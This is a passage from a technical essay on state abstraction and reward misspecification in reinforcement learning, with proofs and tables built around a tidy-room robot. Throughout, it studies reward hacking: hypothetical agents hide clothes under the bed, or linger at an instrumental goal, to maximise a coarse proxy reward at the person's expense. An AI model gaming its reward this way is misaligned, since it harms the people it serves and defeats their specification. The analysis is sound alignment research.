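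Most of the reduction came from states in Four Rooms and from actions in Taxi. Rosas attributes the advantage over exact methods to the fact that exact methods preserve all information about value, including much that makes no difference to the best policy. In a further test, an agent had to keep a ring of two to seven computers running, and the share of detail needed for 99 per cent of full performance fell as the ring grew. All of these problems are small enough to list every state, and the method needs distances between state-action pairs before it can start.

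Those distances depend on the reward. With the lifted reward of Case A, the distance between Put away and Hidden is zero, so nothing in the method favors separating them, however large the designer makes β.

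## When fine states in one block differ in worth

So far the person has simply declared that Tidy is worth 1. If the fine states in a block differ in worth, a single number for the block is best understood as an average:

R̄(x) = Σ w(s) R(s), summing over the fine states s in block x.

R is the true fine reward, and w(s) are the within-block weights. People estimate this sum from experience, without deliberately calculating it. A person who lives with tidy rooms for years finds most of them pleasant, occasionally finds a clean shirt crumpled under the bed, and forms a rough idea of what a tidy room is worth.

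Suppose 95 per cent of the tidy rooms this person has seen were properly put away, worth 1 a step, and 5 per cent had a mess under the bed, worth −3. The coarse state "tidy" then has a reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−3) = 0.8. The lifted reward gives 0.8 to both kinds of room, so an agent that always hides the mess under the bed receives 0.8 on every tidy step, though each of those steps is really worth −3.

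### Where the weights come from

The weights depend on who did the tidying. In Case A, hiding things always works and putting them away works half the time. A cleaner who hides things on one attempt in 39 therefore produces one hidden mess for every 19 rooms that are really tidy, which gives the 5 per cent.

Write d_π(s) for the expected discounted number of steps that policy π spends in state s, and d_π(x) for the total over block x. The weights that π produces are w_π(s) = d_π(s) / d_π(x). If the coarse reward uses the weights of a familiar policy π₀, the true return of any other policy π equals its lifted return plus

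Σ d_π(x) Σ [w_π(s) − w_π₀(s)] R(s),

with the outer sum over blocks and the inner one over the states in each block. This correction is zero for the familiar policy itself. The person's 0.8 is wrong for every individual tidy room, since none is worth 0.8, but it gives exactly the right total for the cleaner. For an agent that always hides things, the correction is −3.8 per tidy step.

| Policy, from Untidy | Share of tidy steps that are Hidden | Lifted return | True return |
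|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cleaner | 5% | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| Always put away | 0% | 5.63 | 7.03 |
| Always hide | 100% | 6.61 | −24.8 |

The cleaner scores slightly higher under the lifted reward than a policy of always putting things away, because occasionally hiding things clears the floor sooner. An agent that starts by copying the cleaner and then improves its lifted return will therefore hide things more often from the beginning. Once it hides them on one attempt in seven, a quarter of tidy rooms have a mess under the bed, and the average worth of a tidy room is zero.

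Updating the average doesn't solve the problem. If the person sees the agent hide everything and lowers Tidy to −3, the agent switches to putting things away, but only because that fails half the time and so produces fewer tidy rooms. The person now sees only real order and raises Tidy to 1, so the agent goes back to hiding things. With these two actions, the only value of Tidy that can match the behaviour it leads to is 0, where the agent has no reason to prefer either action. Van Roy warned that consistent weights may not exist for averages of values, and averages of rewards have a similar weakness.

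The weights shift gradually if the policy changes gradually. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) studies agents that learn on blocks, with each state weighted by how often the current policy visits it. The error in predicting the effect of a policy change depends on how far the change moves those weights. This is one reason to keep an agent close to familiar behaviour.

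### Bounding the loss

Suppose the agent plans in its own fine model, so that the reward is the only source of error. Let U be the largest amount by which any fine state's worth exceeds its block's reward, and L the largest amount by which any fine state's worth falls below it. Every policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the lifted reward understates a policy's return by at most U/(1 − γ) and overstates it by at most L/(1 − γ).

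Write J for the true return, J̄ for the lifted return, π* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the one with the highest lifted return. Then

J(π*) ≤ J̄(π*) + U/(1 − γ) ≤ J̄(π̂) + U/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + (U + L)/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π̂ is at least as good as π* under the lifted reward. The loss is therefore at most (U + L)/(1 − γ). Any average of the true rewards in a block lies within their range, so if those rewards never differ by more than D, neither U nor L exceeds D and the loss is at most 2D/(1 − γ). Setting each block's reward at the midpoint of its range halves this bound to D/(1 − γ).

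In the tidy room, U is 0.2 and L is 3.8, so the bound is 40. The actual loss from an untidy room is 31.8. The bounds on forecasting errors were far looser because they allowed for mistakes that the room's dynamics soon corrected, whereas here the agent makes the mistake on nearly every step.

Choosing a different number for Tidy doesn't improve the bound. Lowering it reduces L and raises U by the same amount, so their sum stays at 4 when only one block is uneven. The average is also a poor guide to the spread. If 99.9 per cent of tidy rooms were worth 1 and the rest were worth −199, Tidy's average would still be 0.8, but the bound would be 2,000. Someone who has never seen one of the rare rooms can't work this out from experience.

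Published bounds of this type usually measure how much optimal values vary within a block, so they take the fine reward as given. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) does this, and uses an estimate of the loss to decide where to split and merge blocks. Under the lifted reward of Case A, this method gives no more reason to split Tidy than Rosas's does.

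*Biased Aggregation, Rollout, and Enhanced Policy Improvement for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a rough estimate of each fine state's value and uses the blocks only to correct it. If the remaining error varies by at most e within each block, the correction is accurate to within e/(1 − γ). The same idea works for rewards. Suppose a designer subtracts 3 whenever there are clothes under the bed and leaves the rest to the coarse reward. The remainder is 1 for Put away and 0 for Hidden, so the spread drops from 4 to 1 and the bound from 40 to 10, but only if the designer thinks to check under the bed.

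### Hackable pairs and simplifications

A bound limits the damage without showing whether the two rewards ever disagree about a change of policy. Skalse and colleagues define their hackable pairs relative to a set of policies, which must contain π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two kinds of unhackable reward pair are of little interest. In the first, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, ties included. In the second, one reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise it.

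They also define a simplification, which must turn at least one strict preference into a tie and may not reverse a preference or break a tie. This is roughly what a person hopes to achieve by describing a task coarsely. Their cleaning robot example shows how easily this can fail. Each row below compares the true worth of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen with the robot's reward for cleaning them.

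| True worth | Robot's reward | Selections in opposite orders | Simplification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None | No, it breaks ties |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic against bedroom and kitchen | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom against kitchen | No |

In the first row, the robot's reward treats the attic as better than the kitchen, although the owner values them equally. This difference keeps the robot's reward from being a simplification, but it doesn't make the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that leaving out details is safe when the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. They add that it generally isn't obvious what a safe reward looks like.

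Both harmless rows are harmless only if the robot makes a definite choice of rooms. In the third row, suppose the robot may also act at random, cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is 1.2, more than the 1 it gets for the kitchen alone, but the owner's expected benefit is 1.5, less than the 2 from the kitchen. A coarse reward that never puts two definite outcomes in the wrong order can therefore still put gambles between them in the wrong order.

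Skalse and colleagues give a second example in which the coarse reward looks even more harmless. An agent on a line can move left, move right or stay still. The true reward is a smooth bell-shaped curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that roughly follows it. Suppose three neighbouring positions A, B and C on the way up the curve have true rewards of 0.11, 0.43 and 0.88, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Staying at B is better than going to A or C with equal probability under the proxy (1 against an average of 0.5), but worse under the true reward (0.43 against an average of about 0.50).

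The step function is a lifted reward with two blocks, low positions and high ones, and it never ranks a worse position above a better one. It fails because a policy is in effect a gamble over positions, and which gamble is better depends on how far apart the rewards are. The true reward rises more from B to C than from A to B, whereas the step function rises only from A to B.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

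Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, deterministic or random, that depends only on the current state, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

The argument is simplest if the agent may also pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Under the first reward, any other policy π is worth the same as a lottery that picks the best policy with some probability α and the worst policy otherwise. Under the second reward, π is worth the same as such a lottery with probability β. If α were smaller than β, a lottery with probability (α + β)/2 would be better than π under the first reward and worse under the second, which would make the pair hackable. If α were larger, the reverse would hold. So α equals β for every policy, and policies have the same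 ranking under both rewards, in order of α.

A policy that responds only to the present state can't remember the result of a lottery, so the full proof uses visit counts. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. The return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a), summing over all states and actions.

If we treat each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point, the return is a linear function of those coordinates. Points with equal return lie on a flat surface, which is a plane in three dimensions.

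1. Start with a policy that gives every action some chance in every state. Small changes to its probabilities can move its point in any direction that the environment's dynamics allow.
2. Draw the surface of equal return for each reward through this point. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and on one side of the crossing is a wedge where the first return is higher and the second is lower.
3. Some policy has its point in that wedge, so the pair is hackable.
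4. If the pair is unhackable, the two surfaces must therefore coincide, and both returns must rise on the same side. Because the returns are linear, agreement around one point extends to all policies.

In the tidy room, a change that keeps the lifted return the same also keeps the number of tidy steps the same. But it can replace Put away with Hidden, and each replacement leaves the person 4 worse off. An agent that makes this replacement and gains even a tiny fraction of a tidy step raises its lifted return and lowers the true return.

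This proof doesn't depend on how much the rewards differ. A lifted reward is hackable whenever it isn't equivalent to the true fine reward, unless one of them is trivial. The only harmless differences in worth within a block are those that cancel out through the shaping, redistribution and scaling described earlier.

The result still holds if we consider only good policies, the ones a competent agent would use. The set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best still contains a small region in which policies can vary in every direction, which is all the proof requires. The set of almost deterministic policies also contains such a region.

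*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two returns as the policy's action probabilities change. If some small change raises one return and lowers the other, the pair is hackable. If no such change exists for any policy in a small region, the two returns must rank all policies the same way.

### A limited choice of policies

The situation improves if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, such as the deterministic ones. For any reward on such a set, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. We can find it by gradually changing the original reward into its negative, which would reverse every preference. A preference has to become a tie before it can reverse. No preference has reversed at the first tie, so the reward at that point is unhackable with the original.

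The path from a reward to its negative must avoid trivial rewards. To guarantee such a path, Skalse and colleagues required only that two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, since any two points lie on a line. A non-trivial reward must rank one of the two policies above the other, so two such rewards either agree and are equivalent, or disagree and are hackable.

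The theorem guarantees that a safe coarse reward exists, but not that the person's reward is safe. If the only plans are always hiding the mess, always putting it away and always leaving it, the lifted reward of 0.8 still ranks hiding first when it is truly the worst. The designer may also have little choice about which distinctions to drop. Skalse and colleagues examine a world with two states in which the agent can go to either state at every step. Its four deterministic policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of these orderings arise from any reward. In each of those 12, a designer can tie only two of the six pairs of policies, one pair at a time, without tying all four policies.

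When a paper reports an unhackable reward, it is therefore important to check which policies the claim covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves this for two policies, the best policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy, so the repaired and true rewards don't rank those two in opposite orders. The result doesn't cover other policies the agent might pass through while learning.

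Skalse and colleagues say their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, however small, and treats a low proxy return with a high true return the same as the opposite case. A dishwashing robot could in principle produce the first kind by neglecting the dishes and solving climate change, but no one needs to worry that it will. They suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting them by how likely an agent is to come across them. They also stress that a hackable pair doesn't have to lead to hacking.

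The bound above helps to separate serious cases from harmless ones. If the person assigns 1 to Tidy and a hidden mess is truly worth 0.99, the pair is hackable, but the loss is at most 0.1 on a scale that runs to 10. If the mess is worth −3, the pair is also hackable, but the loss is almost 32. For someone writing a coarse reward, the size of the differences within blocks is more useful than whether the pair is hackable, since it nearly always is.

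### Rewards that leave features out

Leaving a feature out of a reward also groups states into blocks, because all states that agree on the remaining features get the same reward. A hackable pair of reward functions shows only that this could end badly, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which it is certain to.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot gets a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and it keeps improving the proxy towards the highest level the world allows. The result also needs two conditions:

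- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the ignored attributes has a sufficiently low floor.

Then, for any level of utility, however low, a low enough floor ensures that the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below that level. Among the feasible states at or above the level, one has the highest proxy. From that state, the robot can lower an ignored attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This raises the proxy, so the new state must be below the level. A robot that raises the proxy as far as it can therefore ends up below the level.

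The boundedness condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use are sums of separate contributions from each attribute, increasing any attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, so early results would make the proxy look good. After that the total falls, reaching 14.1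 when diversity and well-being are at zero.

The loss in these figures is modest because every attribute has a minimum of zero, so the total can't be negative. Losses can be arbitrarily large only if some attribute can keep getting worse. In the tidy room, nothing is worse than −3 a step, so the loss can't exceed the bound of 40.

The assumption that every attribute competes for resources is also strong. A robot rewarded only for clear floors gains nothing by repainting the walls, because their colour doesn't affect its task. It does neglect the space under the bed, because hiding things there is faster than tidying them carefully. When leaving features out, a person should therefore worry most about those that take a lot of time or other resources to maintain.

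### Is there a true fine reward?

Every loss calculated so far is measured against a true fine reward. This assumes that people's values exist independently of the categories they think in, and that the categories only summarise those values. There is a philosophical case against this assumption, at least for human beings.

The presupposition is reasonable for a machine that someone builds for a purpose, because the designer settles the reward first and then looks for the categories that serve it best. Ho and colleagues (2022) make this precise. They score a simplified picture of a problem by the expected utility of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for the effort of thinking with it. A vacuuming robot needs to track where the dust is, and an ironing robot needs to track which shirts are creased. We could guess each machine's purpose from its categories, but the categories would add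 nothing to what its reward already specifies.

Human categories have other origins. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) asked French and German speakers to press a key whenever a new event began in a video. The French speakers were more likely to do so when a moving figure changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Past values may also shape categories. Someone who grew up in a house where visitors might call at any moment may still sort rooms into those fit for visitors and those that aren't, even if they now sincerely say they don't care what visitors think. Their upbringing explains this sorting, not their present reward, and it still affects what they do on a Saturday morning.

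On this argument, such categories are part of how the person values things. Seidman (2008) gives different reasons for a related view: limited creatures can reasonably decide among a few coarse possibilities, and caring about someone partly consists in noticing the distinctions that matter to them. On the simpler view, the person with the visitors' rooms has outdated categories and should replace them. On the view that categories are part of valuing, the person is ambivalent, and might resolve the conflict either by no longer sorting rooms this way or by realising that they still care about being ready for company.

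One objection is that categories often reflect ignorance or prejudice, and calling them values seems to excuse this. A defender of the view can answer that values are open to criticism too, and that a conflict between someone's categories and their explicit judgements is a reason to re-examine both. The limited evidence is a more serious weakness. Studies of how people divide up videos show that categories vary for reasons other than present reward, but they don't show that the categories carry value. Someone who holds the simpler view can therefore accept all the findings and call the categories habits.

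The argument also doesn't apply to ideal reasoners. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of a broad possibility is the average of the desirabilities of the finer ones it contains, each weighted by its probability given that the broad one occurs. Dividing the possibilities differently therefore never changes the desirability of an act. This is the same average as at the start of this section, except that an ideal reasoner would recompute the weights for each act under consideration, which the person who gives Tidy a fixed 0.8 doesn't do.

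If what people value depends partly on the categories they use, ranking preservation needs a new definition, because there may be no single fine ranking to preserve. One option is to define the true fine reward as the one the person would report after seeing all the fine states. But asking people whether they mind clothes under the bed introduces a distinction they didn't have before, and their answer may depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. The definition would therefore have to specify how to ask, and two reasonable procedures could produce different rewards.

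Another option is to allow a range of fine rewards and require the lifted reward to preserve only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Suppose a hidden mess could reasonably be worth anything from −3 to 1 a step. Putting things away is then better than leaving them on the floor, 7.03 to 0, for every value in that range. Hiding them is worth between −24.8 and 8.26, so its rank depends on the value chosen. A lifted reward of 1 for Tidy meets the requirement because it ranks putting things away above leaving them on the floor. It also ranks hiding them first, which the requirement allows but does not imply. Strict ranking preservation across the whole range is impossible, because different fine rewards in the range give different rankings.

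Alternatively, someone who has only ever distinguished Tidy from Untidy may really be indifferent to everything else, in which case the robot that hides the clothes has done nothing wrong. If they look under the bed and are upset, they could conclude that they had always wanted the clothes put away, which would make the loss of 32 units in Case A the robot's mistake. They could also conclude that they had wanted a clear floor and now want something more, in which case the loss comes from their change of mind.

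## When the coarse model predicts wrongly

In Case B the lifted reward is right, but the forecasts are wrong because the partition isn't stable. Whether this harms the person depends on how they arrived at the reward.

### Why no single transition table is right

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Allen, Parikh and colleagues, contains a four-state example with no randomness. The states are a left end, a right end and two middle states, which the coarse model merges into one block. One action, here called "enter", takes the agent from an end into the middle. The other, "leave", takes it from the middle back to an end. The end it returns to depends on the end it entered from.

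If the two middle states get equal weights, the coarse table gives a probability of 0.5 that leaving leads to the left end. The correct probability is 1 for an agent that has just entered from the left. Remembering the previous step isn't enough to fix this, because the agent can repeat "enter" any number of times in the middle, and the correct probability then depends on where it was before those steps.

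A forecaster can replace the fixed weights with a belief, meaning a probability for each fine state in the block, and update it from the whole history. This turns the coarse model into a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to plan in. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that forecasts based on the full coarse history don't depend on the agent's policy, as long as the agent acts only on that history. A robot that sees the fine states can violate this condition. If it dusts the shelves only when clothes are under the bed, a person who sees it dusting a tidy room should expect the mess to return soon, although dusting has no effect on the clothes.

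The alternative is to ignore the history and plan as if the blocks were Markov. Vereecken and colleagues stress that many coarse MDPs are then possible, one for each choice of weights. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) calls them surrogate MDPs and looks for a small one whose optimal policy is nearly optimal in the real environment. As we saw, such a surrogate exists for the first doorway reward but not for Case B.

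### When an abstraction is Markov

Allen and colleagues call an abstraction Markov if the agent can infer as much about the fine state from the present block as from the whole coarse history. They prove that two conditions are sufficient for this. Let s and s′ be successive fine states, in blocks x and y, and let all probabilities be those under the agent's policy at a given time step.

1. Inverse model: P(a | s, s′) = P(a | x, y). Knowing the fine states before and after a move reveals no more about the action than knowing the blocks does.
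2. Density ratio: P(y | x) / P(y) = P(s′ | x) / P(s′).

We can rearrange the second condition as P(s′ | x) / P(y | x) = P(s′) / P(y). The left side is the share of s′ among arrivals in y from x, and the right side is its share among all visits to y. So knowing the previous block must not help predict which fine state in y the agent has reached. Both conditions must hold for every policy that treats the states of a block alike.

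Case B violates both conditions. Suppose that in an untidy room the robot is equally likely to hide things or put them away. A move from Untidy to Hidden shows that it hid them, but a move from Untidy to Tidy doesn't show which it did, so the first condition fails. In the long run, 29 per cent of tidy rooms have a mess under the bed. The share is 67 per cent among rooms that were untidy one step earlier and 18 per cent among those that were already tidy, so the second condition fails too.

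The first condition alone isn't sufficient. In the four-state example, the blocks identify the action as accurately as the fine states do, yet the abstraction isn't Markov. The two conditions together are slightly stronger than necessary, because an abstraction can be Markov when the first holds only on average over the states in a block.

An abstraction can be Markov in this sense without having a stable partition. Suppose that "enter" now leads to either middle state with equal probability, wherever the agent takes it. History then doesn't help predict which middle state the agent is in, and 0.5 is the right forecast for any agent that treats the two alike. The partition still isn't stable, because leaving leads left from one middle state and right from the other. A robot that can tell them apart can repeat "enter" until it lands in the first one and then leave, so it always comes out on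 the left and the coarse forecast is wrong for it.

Case A is the reverse. Its partition is stable, so we can forecast when a tidy room will become untidy without knowing the history. But the abstraction isn't Markov, because the history shows whether the robot hid the clothes. We need that information to predict the true reward, though it doesn't help predict the lifted one.

Allen and colleagues train a network to learn an abstraction using both conditions, without any reward. One part of the network predicts the action from the codes of two successive states, and another part learns to distinguish real successive pairs from shuffled ones. On a six-by-six grid shown only as noisy images, an agent using these codes learned as well as one given its true coordinates. Unlike training on the lifted reward, this training would favor separating Put away from Hidden in Case A, because the network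 can't predict which action the robot took if both have the same code. But the network would also separate any other states that the robot reaches by different actions, whether or not the person cares about the difference.

### When the forecast gets into the reward

A robot that plans in its own fine model handles Case B well because the person's reward describes what they ultimately want. This no longer works if the person used their forecasts to choose the reward.

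Suppose the person works out from their own model that hiding things is the best plan, and adds a bonus of b each time the robot does it. The bonus doesn't change the best plan in that model. In the fine model of Case B, a robot that always hides things spends 3.79 discounted steps in an untidy room and collects the bonus on each of them, for a total of 6.21 + 3.79b. If b is above about 0.22, this exceeds the 7.03 for putting things away, so the robot hides the clothes.

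The bonus goes wrong because it rewards a means to the goal. People often reward means deliberately, because a robot learns faster if it gets some reward before it reaches the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result when the person's forecasts are correct.

The example has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, the agent can stay or try to move to the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. The attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and always leads back to the common state. The person cares about the average reward per step, so the best policy is to keep moving. The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average of −1.

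The value V* of a state is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average under the best policy. (Without discounting, the plain sum would be infinite.) A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V*.

The table uses M = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, with values and proxy rewards shifted so that both are 0 at the common state.

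| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 97.0 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.0 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal, where it gets 97.0 at every step. If it kept moving, it would reach the terminal goal only about once in a hundred steps, and its proxy reward would average 10.7. Because it stays, the person gets −1 per step instead of 9.8. This happens even though the proxy looks like a good approximation, with a far higher reward for the terminal goal than for anything else. With these values of M and ε, the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever β is above about 0.011.

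Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every optimal policy for the proxy is the worst possible for the person if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the proof, ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are enough.

Potential shaping can also add something like value to the reward, but the added terms cancel along any path. The conflated reward instead gives the agent the value of a state at every step it spends there.

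Marklund and colleagues name two features that make an environment sensitive to this mistake: the agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some states that have high value but a reward well below average. The tidy room lacks the first feature. Suppose the robot needs one step to put the clothes in a basket and another to move them to the wardrobe, and the room then stays tidy with probability 0.9 per step. The robot will leave the clothes in the basket forever only if the reward for the basket is more than 10/11 of the reward for Tidy. The basket's value is halfway between the values of Untidy and Tidy, so even if the reward consisted entirely of value, the basket would get only half as much as Tidy, and the robot would still move the clothes to the wardrobe.

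The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real rewards to fit their definition of conflation less neatly. They do find the pattern in earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and others (2018), in which agents learned from rewards inferred from people's judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Reaching the key ends the level, but the agent can easily reach the top of the ladder repeatedly. The agent received learned reward for getting to the top rung, and it stayed there.

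In this analysis the person at least knows what each state is worth as a means. Someone who plans with a faulty coarse model may reward a state that is worth nothing as a means, as the person with the bonus for hiding does.

### Rewards as evidence of expectations

If a reward may contain mistaken forecasts, the robot can ask what the person expected the reward to lead to. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) develop this idea in *Expectation Alignment*. They assume that the person starts with expectations about which states the robot will visit, then looks for a reward that would produce this behaviour in the person's own model of the task.

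An expectation in their framework is a limit on the robot's discounted visit count for some set of states. "Never enter the study" requires a count of zero for the study, and "go to the kitchen" requires a count above zero for the kitchen. A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the person's model. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates at least one of them in that model, so the definition doesn't require a true reward.

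Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that sometimes no reward the supervisor would accept can produce the behaviour they want. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act after that. A supervisor who has the switches mixed up will accept only rewards that favour the wrong switch. But this depends on attaching rewards to actions, so that the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the robot would choose the right switch despite the supervisor's confusion.

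But rewarding outcomes isn't always enough. Suppose someone wants both fish and lentils to make up at least 30 per cent of their dinners, and the robot can choose among three meal plans.

| Plan | Person's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% fish, 35% lentils, 30% takeaway | The same |
| 2 | 80% fish, 20% lentils | 20% fish, 80% lentils |
| 3 | 100% takeaway | The same |

Plan 1 is the only acceptable plan in either model. Let f, l and t be the rewards for a dinner of each kind. In the person's model, plan 1 beats plan 2 only if l + 2t > 3f, and it beats plan 3 only if f + l > 2t. In the robot's model, plan 1 beats plan 2 only if f + 2t > 3l. Adding the first and third inequalities gives 2t > f + l, which contradicts the second, so no reward for dinners makes plan 1 the best choice in both models. This person wants a balance, and any reward that produces it in one model depends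 on what the other plans would have led to.

The algorithm in Mechergui and Sreedharan handles simple expectations about which states the robot must visit and which it must avoid. It assumes that the robot knows the person's model, and that the person expects the robot to choose any policy that is optimal in that model.

1. In the person's model, find every state that no optimal policy visits. The forbidden states must be among these, because the person would have rejected a reward that led the robot into one.
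2. Find every state that all optimal policies visit. The required states must be among these.
3. In the robot's model, look for a policy that visits all the possibly required states and avoids all the possibly forbidden ones.
4. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, update the two lists and try again.

Each search is a linear program over visit counts. Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, randomly changing the person's model by, for example, misplacing obstacles or omitting a moving walkway. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as evidence about the true reward. The table shows averages for the largest grids.

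| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Expectations that the simplified inverse reward design violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The method took less than four minutes even on these grids, and by design it returns only policies that violate no expectation. Minimax-regret querying, an older query method, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because that method couldn't ask questions. The simplified version also skipped its inference step and rewarded or penalised every candidate state. The answers came from the correct lists, so the experiment didn't test whether people can answer the questions.

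Treating the reward as evidence can also make things worse. Suppose that in Case B the person knows all three of the robot's states but still believes that hidden mess lasts as long as real order. The optimal plan in their model is to hide things, which never leads to Put away, so the algorithm lists Put away as possibly forbidden. Always hiding things avoids that state and visits every state on the other list, so the robot does this without asking anything, and the person gets 6.21. If the robot had taken the reward literally, it would have put the clothes away, and the person would have gotten 7.03.

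A robot should take a reward literally if it states what the person ultimately wants, and treat it as evidence of what they want if the person chose it for the behaviour they thought it would produce. The reward function doesn't show which applies. Neither approach helps if the bonus for hiding is large enough, because both the literal reward and the person's expectations then lead the robot to hide the clothes.

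### Subgoals that nobody mentions

A person may also leave something out of their instructions because they think it will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., AAAI 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route crosses the river and goes through the city centre, which they would like to see. A robot that knows about the metro can reach the museum but miss both.

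In the tourist's model, the city centre is a bottleneck, a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the person's model that the person also wants the robot to pass through. A policy achieves a set of implicit subgoals if every path it can take to the goal passes through every subgoal in the set.

The robot may not know the person's model exactly, but whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Even infinitely many candidate models can differ in only finitely many ways about what is possible. Tulli and colleagues go through these cases, collect all the bottlenecks, and find the largest sets of them that the robot can achieve together in its own model. If the robot can achieve all of them together, it doesn't need to ask the person anything. Otherwise it asks whether particular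 states matter, until it either has a policy that is sure to include every implicit subgoal or knows that no such policy exists.

Choosing the questions is itself a planning problem, in which each state records the answers so far and each question carries a large penalty. To make this problem smaller, the robot first asks about the bottlenecks that it can't reach. This order doesn't always minimise the expected number of questions. Tulli and colleagues state that it does, on the grounds that the robot will have to ask about those states eventually, but the robot can sometimes finish without asking about them. Suppose the tourist cares about a closed bridge with probability 0.01 and about each of two landmarks with probability 0.99, and the robot can visit either landmark but not both. If the robot starts with the landmarks, it will usually learn after two questions that the request is impossible,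 and won't need to ask about the bridge. It asks about 2.0 questions on average, compared with about 3.0 if it starts with the bridge.

Tulli and colleagues compared this strategy with asking about every bottleneck in tests on small grid worlds. On four-by-four grids, asking about every bottleneck took an average of 3.7 to 4.8 questions, depending on the task, while this strategy took 2.0 to 3.3. On eight-by-eight grids, the strategy reduced the number from 11.6 to 3.2 in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, Four Rooms, both methods took 3.2. Finding the achievable sets took over five minutes on these grids, which have only 64 states, so a real city would need a faster method.

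They also ran a study with 54 people. Each participant answered questions from two robots, watched videos of them carrying out a task, and then said which robot they would buy. One robot asked about every location or action, and the other asked a single question about a critical bottleneck. In the tour-guide scenario, the thorough robot asked 22 questions, and 20 of the 28 participants preferred the single-question robot. In an office scenario, where the task was fetching coffee, the thorough robot asked only five questions. There, 17 of the 26 participants preferred the single-question robot, which could easily be chance. Overall, 68.5 per cent preferred the single-question robot.

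This shows that people dislike long questionnaires, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds what they want, because the scenarios told the participants what to want. The method also assumes that people answer every question correctly. In the study, only 68 per cent of answers matched the best way of carrying out the task, and nearly everyone got the question about loading coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take the errors as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's, but the errors are also a reason to doubt that a robot can rely on a single answer.

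### When the states differ too

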